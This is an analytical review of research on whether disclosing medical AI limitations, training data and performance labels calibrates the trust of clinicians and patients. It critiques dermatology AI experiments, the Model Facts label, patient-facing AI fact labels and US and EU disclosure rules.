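All four groups that learned more about the model, including the one that saw unfavourable examples, reported higher average trust than the basic group, possibly because they took the extra information as a sign of competence or honesty. The limitations were also mild compared with the mislabelled photographs and unbalanced data that lowered trust in other experiments. Many people would expect blurring to cause problems for any tool that analyses photographs.

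The researchers conclude that disclosing limitations affected the calibration of case-by-case ratings. The limitation and basic groups differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. However, the results section includes only the number of differences, not which group was closer to the benchmark.

A general rise in trust could produce this mixed pattern by itself. Suppose average trust rises from 67 to 73. Its distance from a benchmark of 85 falls from 18 points to 12, but its distance from a benchmark of 60 grows from 7 to 13. Its distance from a benchmark of 70 is 3 points both before and after. Calibration would appear to improve, worsen or stay the same depending on the benchmark, although people had only moved every slider up.

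Comparing trust with the model's actual accuracy does not favour disclosure either. Average trust in individual predictions did not differ significantly in any group from the model's accuracy on the cases people saw, so the basic group's trust was already roughly right on average. In the questionnaire, only the basic group's general trust did not differ significantly from that accuracy. This group reported the least trust, so the others probably trusted the model too much, if a questionnaire score can be compared with a percentage of right answers.

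### Did experience matter more than disclosure?

The researchers concluded that people's experience with the model influenced them more than anything they had read beforehand. The set of cases people saw explained on average about 31% of the variance in how far their case-by-case trust was from the benchmarks. The introduction explained about another 3%. They took this as a sign that participants had noticed how well the model performed on their cases.

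That does not follow, because the benchmarks differed between sets. If every participant gave every prediction a 70, and the model were right for 60% of the cases in one set, 70% in another and 90% in a third, the distances would be 10, 0 and 20 points. The set of cases would explain all of the variation in calibration, even though no participant had noticed anything about the model's performance.

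The ratings themselves are a fairer test, and the contrast almost disappears in them. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variance in case-by-case trust, and the introduction explained another 5.4%. The 6.4% need not mean that people recognised good and bad predictions, because they may have responded to the displayed reliability scores, which could also have differed between sets.

The evidence on learning over time is similarly weak. Trust in individual predictions fell by about 0.2 points per case, or roughly three points over the whole task (p = 0.007). The trend was no longer significant when the researchers added the introductions to the analysis, and they inferred that experience no longer explained the change. But the estimate was still 0.2 points per case, and it was bound to be less precise because it now described only the limitation group, about a fifth of the participants.

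The researchers also tried to test whether trust moved closer to the benchmarks over the 15 cases, but their statistical models did not give reliable estimates. They found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but the question remains open.

People can learn from experience how accurate a model is only if they can tell when it is wrong, which is hard for a layperson looking at a mole. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) reports a survey of 156 people in which confidence did not fall significantly after an AI gave wrong advice. Some of them may have missed the mistake. In another experiment, people classified familiar and unfamiliar things with an AI's help, and used its accuracy on the familiar ones to decide how much to trust it on the rest. Clinicians can often do the same, because they know the answer in many routine cases.

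### Three ratings that measured nearly the same thing

Participants' ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93. The correlation with estimated accuracy was 0.87 for trust and 0.91 for trustworthiness. The researchers merged the trust and trustworthiness ratings and concluded that participants may not reliably distinguish these concepts without more guidance.

The study's design may have encouraged this. Participants answered all three questions about each of 15 predictions, and the 10% who best estimated the model's accuracy could earn a £1.50 bonus, so they had a reason to think about accuracy throughout. Some may also have copied the reliability score onto all three sliders.

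If the trust ratings were estimates of accuracy, comparing them with the model's accuracy makes more sense, but they are weaker evidence of participants' willingness to depend on the model. Participants never had to decide whether a lesion needed treatment or even a doctor's opinion, so the study did not measure overreliance or underreliance.

### Persuasive explanations for laypeople and physicians

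The Nature Medicine experiment did observe decisions. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports results for 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The journal published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) gives the same main figures for the published version.

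The laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in photographs that could show any of 34 conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence level. Some groups also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. To produce the written explanations, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4V each diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to justify that diagnosis from the image. The table shows how much the AI's advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

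| Shown with the prediction | Laypeople, right advice | Laypeople, wrong advice | Physicians, all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

The written explanations made correct advice more helpful to laypeople and wrong advice more harmful. The gap between the two effects was significantly wider than with only the confidence level (p = 0.032), although neither effect alone differed significantly. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made laypeople's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

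Laypeople still gained most overall from the written explanations (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the confidence level alone), because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same with a worse model, the written explanations would still be the better choice as long as the model was right at least 58% of the time.

Wrong advice lowered laypeople's accuracy more than right advice raised it, but they did not necessarily follow wrong advice more readily. They were right about 70% of the time before seeing any advice, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. If that starting accuracy was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, right advice with a written explanation corrected 44% of their mistakes, and wrong advice with one made 30% of their correct answers wrong. With the confidence level alone, the figures would be 28% and 21%. On this assumption,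 people distinguished somewhat between right and wrong advice, and the written explanations made both more persuasive.

### How well did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong advice from the AI changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about two points, whatever explanation came with it. With correct advice, their accuracy rose by 22 to 35 points more than with wrong advice, depending on the explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI made mistakes.

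The physicians' accuracy is poor evidence of whether they resisted the AI's wrong advice. Working alone, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could hardly fall. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, a physician thinks the rash is psoriasis, and the AI wrongly suggests eczema. If the physician switches to eczema, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy stays at zero. To measure resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

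They also compared the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task, and classified more of the students as deferential. But they defined deferential participants as those who gave right answers only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing two cases in a row where the AI was wrong, and could then count as deferential. The measure doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer, so less skilled people will tend to look more deferential.

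More encouragingly, physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy when they were given written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. The published p-value implies that the 0.49 figure is based on only about 26 physicians. It also appears to compare physicians with one another, rather than comparing each physician's right diagnoses with their wrong ones.

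### Would clinicians react to limitations as the public did?

The public may respond differently from clinicians. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's view that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas other people may use the explanation to form one. A dermatologist who reads that blurring can alter a prediction can also examine the mole and judge whether the prediction is plausible. The MedAssist survey and its pilot also suggest that extra detail reassures laypeople more than physicians.

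However, expertise does not always protect clinicians from misleading AI predictions. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the AI's explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust in it and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

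*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a later study of dermatologists, did find a significant improvement in accuracy. It found no correlation between how much the explanations helped and how experienced the dermatologists were (−0.08, p = 0.55), so experience within a specialty may matter less than the difference between a specialist and a layperson.

None of these studies told clinicians about a model's limitations and then measured whether they followed its wrong predictions less often. The UK experiment gives reason to doubt that a general notice would have this effect, since the notice it tested raised laypeople's trust, if it changed their trust at all. But that result is weak evidence of how a clinician would react to a specific weakness that she could check for in her patient.

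The timing of the prediction may also matter. Xu and colleagues found that showing physicians the AI's suggestion before they made their own diagnosis, rather than after, increased the share classified as deferential by 19 points in the group with written explanations. That figure depends on the same flawed definition, but both orders used the same task, so case difficulty is less likely to explain the increase. A physician who makes her own diagnosis first can compare it with the prediction and use a warning about the model's limitations to decide between them.

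## Data disclosure on AI labels and in regulation

Outside experiments, clinicians and patients may learn about a model's limits from a label, which briefly summarizes what the model does, how well it works and when not to use it. The Model Facts label, designed for clinicians, includes warnings that they can apply to individual patients. Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of certified health record software to make similar information available, but this requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Researchers who tested labels on patients mainly asked those patients how much they trusted the device.

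### The Model Facts label

Sendak, Gao and colleagues built a model that estimated, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. They intended it to prompt early discussions about palliative care and how intensively to treat. After someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care, they proposed the one-page label in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (2020).

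The team recalled a model that Microsoft researchers described in 2015. It rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less treatment could have harmed patients with asthma. The records behind such a model might be complete and accurate, so a data-quality score would not reveal the problem. Clinicians would need to know how doctors had treated the patients in the data.

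Sendak and colleagues illustrated the label with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Section of the label | What it tells clinicians |
|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is and where the hospital uses it |
| Summary | What the model is for |
| Mechanism | How it calculates the risk score and, in the example, where and when the training data were collected |
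| Validation and performance | How well it works, including for local patients |
| Uses and directions | Which patients it is for and how to use it |
| Warnings | When not to use it |
| Other information | Links to publications and further details |

The label has no section on the training data, although Sendak and colleagues mention the data's demographic make-up as something clinicians may need to know immediately. The warnings are more useful for calibrating clinicians' trust. According to them, clinicians should use the sepsis model only in settings where someone has evaluated it. They should not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and they should not let it assign treatment automatically.

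A clinician can apply these warnings without knowing any statistics, because she knows whether her patient is in intensive care or has already had sepsis. So the label helps her distinguish between patients, even though it is the same for all of them. However, the warnings mainly mark the limits of what the developers have tested. She would not learn from them that a particular blood test was missing for half the patients in the training data, unless the developers chose to add that.

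Sendak and colleagues also argue that the AUC gives no practical guidance to a clinician who has received an alert. This may help explain why the 420 physicians in the MedAssist survey did not clearly respond to a longer description that included the AUC. The sepsis label adds the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. That share depends on how common sepsis is, so each hospital needs its own version of the label and has to keep it up to date.

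Sendak and colleagues wrote that the proposed label needed rigorous testing before anyone adopted it, and noted that researchers had already tested similar "Drug Facts" boxes in several randomised trials. They also left open where clinicians should find the label, particularly when a prediction arrives as a text message and it is unclear that a model produced it.

### US rules on source attributes

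The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule required certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to provide 31 "source attributes". These covered the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks and limits, training data, validation, performance and maintenance, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the rule's repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

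The rule required plain-language descriptions, but developers did not have to show them to clinicians beside a prediction. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers could display the information directly, place it behind further screens or link to it. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes the rule as requiring displays for clinicians at the point of care, but a link would have met the requirement.

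The rule was better suited to the people who choose a hospital's software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), a guide to the requirement, quotes a provision that lets "a limited set of identified users" activate predictive tools. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* says that the attributes were meant to help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

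Software developers also had to fill in the attributes for any predictive tool they supplied as part of their product, even if another company had made it. For other tools, the software only had to let users enter the information. ONC had proposed that the software should clearly indicate when another party's attributes were unavailable, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A clinician could therefore use a tool without any notice that information about its data was missing.

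In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source-attribute requirement. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule, HTI-5, was less sweeping than the proposal but still removed the source attributes. The rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, which, according to Pennic, included monitoring them for drift. GAO's review of the rule for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its main effective date as 28 December, so the source-attribute requirement will have lasted just under two years.

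### Did clinicians need the labels?

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already covered the safety of algorithms. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams who buy tools and check their safety.

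The commenters have a good point. A hospital committee can use a description of training data before a tool reaches any patient. If it learns that the data include almost no children, it can keep the tool out of the children's ward. Clinicians then don't have to remember the flaw or adjust their trust in the tool. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

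ONC's point about clinicians is also plausible, since few people would leave a patient's record to read 31 items about a model. But it shows only that links are a poor way to reach clinicians. They might pay more attention to a short warning beside the prediction, shown only for patients to whom it applies. Requiring such a warning would have been a smaller change than removing the labels, though it could have added to the alerts that clinicians already ignore.

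### European rules and FDA recommendations

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to examine their training data for gaps and possible biases. They must also give deployers instructions that describe the system's limitations and, where appropriate, its training data. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which in medicine is often a hospital. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

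Instructions that reach a hospital may still not reach its clinicians. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people involved in introducing AI at hospitals in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Hospitals sometimes left clinicians out of early development and purchasing to save the clinicians' time, and even people directly involved in purchasing found the process hard to follow. One hospital's head of IT said that physicians in particular skipped the training needed to use such systems. These findings concern the introduction of AI in general, but information about data has to pass through the same departments.

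In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended in draft guidance that the labelling of AI devices describe their development data, performance and known limitations. Such guidance is not legally binding. Many predictive tools in health record software are also outside the FDA's device review, according to Nonalgorithmic, so the end of the source attributes leaves a gap that the FDA's recommendations do not fill.

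None of these provisions requires anyone to warn a clinician when a flaw in the data affects the patient she is treating. HTI-1 came closest by requiring software to make the information accessible to users, but users still had to look for it and work out whether it applied to their patient.

### A label with several layers

Designers often arrange long labels in layers, with a short summary first and the details behind it. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) built a layered label for patients and discussed it with 18 people who had experience of heart problems. The label described two fictional tools: AF Watch, a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat; and HP Index, which predicts low blood pressure during surgery. From a summary screen, people could open seven more screens, including separate ones for warnings,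 accuracy and limitations.

Splitting a label into layers can keep it readable, but it also determines what most people see. The AF Watch summary listed an accuracy of 84% in a study of 400,000 patients, a recommendation from clinicians and FDA clearance. The limitations, such as a lack of demographic data and real-world testing, were on another screen, so a busy reader would have missed them.

The 84% was also easy to misread. It was the positive predictive value, meaning that 84 out of 100 alerts were right. Suppose 1,000 people wear such a watch, 50 of them have atrial fibrillation, and the app alerts 25 people, 21 of them correctly. Its positive predictive value is 84%, but it has missed 29 of the 50 people with the condition. Its overall accuracy is still 96.7%, because it correctly sent no alert to 946 of the 950 people without the condition. A patient who took 84% as her chance of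 getting an alert if she had the condition would be twice as confident as she should be, since that chance is only 42%. Four participants did ask about the consequences of false alarms or missed cases.

Three participants valued the limitations screen. One said, "I like the honesty of it", and would have been sceptical of a tool that claimed to be 100% accurate. This supports the idea that people take an admitted flaw as a sign of candour. But Yoo and colleagues did not measure trust in the tools, so it is unclear whether the screen raised trust, or whether patients from groups with little data became more cautious.

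Regulatory status seemed to matter more. Nine participants said that FDA clearance, or the lack of it, affected their trust. After reading that HP Index had no FDA authorisation, one felt that it had "gone backwards in credibility". Yoo and colleagues warn that some people stopped considering a tool's other features once they knew its regulatory status, and that patients may wrongly assume that approval means the training data are representative.

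### Which facts raised patients' trust?

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, measured how much each kind of information affected trust. The participants were 340 US adults who had recently seen a primary care or heart doctor, and 78% had a university degree. They read labels for a fictional smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation.

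In one experiment, participants saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose which device they would trust more and which they would rather use. The labels varied in eight ways, so the researchers could estimate how much each fact changed the probability that participants chose a device.

| Difference between the labels | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use (percentage points) |
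|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High rather than low performance | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Results checked by the patient's clinician | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care mentioned | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data shared only if the patient opts in | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Expert endorsement mentioned | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External rather than internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | +0.1 | +0.7 |

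Some of these labels described a poor model, because the performance row was partly meant to compare good figures with bad ones. Patients trusted the better device more, as calibration requires. But mentioning regulatory approval had at least as large an effect on trust. Based on these averages, patients would choose a device with approval and low performance about as often as one with high performance and no mention of approval.

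Patients can reasonably give approval some weight, because it suggests that someone has checked the performance figures. Letting approval outweigh a large difference in those figures is harder to justify. How large a difference it should outweigh depends on what the regulator examined, and few patients know that.

None of the labels described poor training data. The closest feature was validation, which can be internal (testing a model on patients from the same source as its training data) or external (testing it on patients from other sources). External validation is better evidence that a model will work for new patients, but it affected trust only about a seventh as much as approval did.

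Patients may not have understood the difference. Zhu and colleagues say that a lack of understanding does not explain the patients' preferences, because in 84% of ratings patients agreed that the label was easy to understand. But the researchers did not test whether patients knew what external validation meant. Elsewhere, they suggest that such information may be too abstract or poorly understood. They also point out that phrases like "tested and evaluated" may have reassured people whichever kind of validation the label described.

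Performance raised trust by 22 points among people with higher health literacy, compared with 11 among the others. But approval also had a larger effect on the more literate group, at 25 points compared with 14. They may have read all the labels more carefully, without giving performance more weight relative to approval.

### Approval and second opinions

In the other experiment, each participant rated four labels one at a time. Participants agreed that they would trust the device's results in 71% of the ratings, although half the label designs described low performance. Labels describing high performance raised the odds of a more trusting answer by 48% compared with low-performance labels. A person with a 66% chance of agreeing after reading a low-performance label would have about a 74% chance after reading a high-performance one.

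The results for second opinions are more worrying. Mentioning approval reduced the odds that patients would agree more strongly that they would seek one by 37%, and mentioning that a clinician checked the results reduced them by 25%. Mentioning high performance had no statistically significant effect (a 20% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 4% increase). Patients have less need of a second opinion if their own clinician really does check every result, but approval gives no such protection against a mistake in an individual case.

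The paper's abstract also lists the device's benefit over usual care among the facts that increased trust and intention to use it. The detailed results show no significant effect on either, with odds ratios of 0.83 for trust and 0.99 for intention. One possible reason is that the researchers adjusted these results for how credible and useful people found each label. Information about benefits made the label seem more credible, so the adjustment may have removed part of the information's effect on trust.

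All the answers were about a fictional device. Patients said what they would trust or use, but none received an alert or had to decide how to respond to one, so the study did not measure reliance.

### When the most trusted label is the worse one

Designers who choose labels by how much trust they produce have a reason to leave out discouraging information. Suppose researchers test two labels on a good device and a poor one, and patients rate their trust from 0 to 100.

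| | Trust in the good device | Trust in the poor device | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Label A | 80 | 75 | 77.5 |
| Label B | 75 | 45 | 60 |

Label A increases trust in both devices, but patients can barely tell the devices apart. Label B lowers average trust but widens the gap in trust between the devices from 0 to 30 points. If the researchers had tested only the good device, both labels would have looked successful, with A slightly better.

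Yoo and colleagues describe fostering trust as the ultimate goal of AI documentation, which favours label A. But they also worry that without suitable information, patients may trust a tool without good reason or reject one that would help them. This concern is a stronger argument for their work, because patients cannot judge a device if the label omits what they need to know or buries it among facts they do not understand. Researchers therefore have to find out which facts people notice and use.

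Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that a label has limited space, and they present their experiments as a first step towards deciding what to put on it. They acknowledge that transparency alone does not calibrate trust and that reassurance can create misplaced confidence. They say they used a fictional device because giving patients different performance figures for a real one would mean deceiving some of them about their care.

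That is a good reason to use a fictional device, but researchers could use the same method to test a label that discloses poor training data. For example, some participants could read that the developers had trained the app on few people over 65, and the researchers could compare older and younger participants' reactions. If only the older participants became more cautious, the disclosure would have worked as intended.

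A fact that hardly changes trust, such as external validation, may be unimportant to patients, or they may not see why it matters. Zhu and colleagues recommend explaining such facts in terms of a patient's own care. For external validation, that could mean saying that nobody has tested the app on patients from other hospitals, instead of using the technical term.
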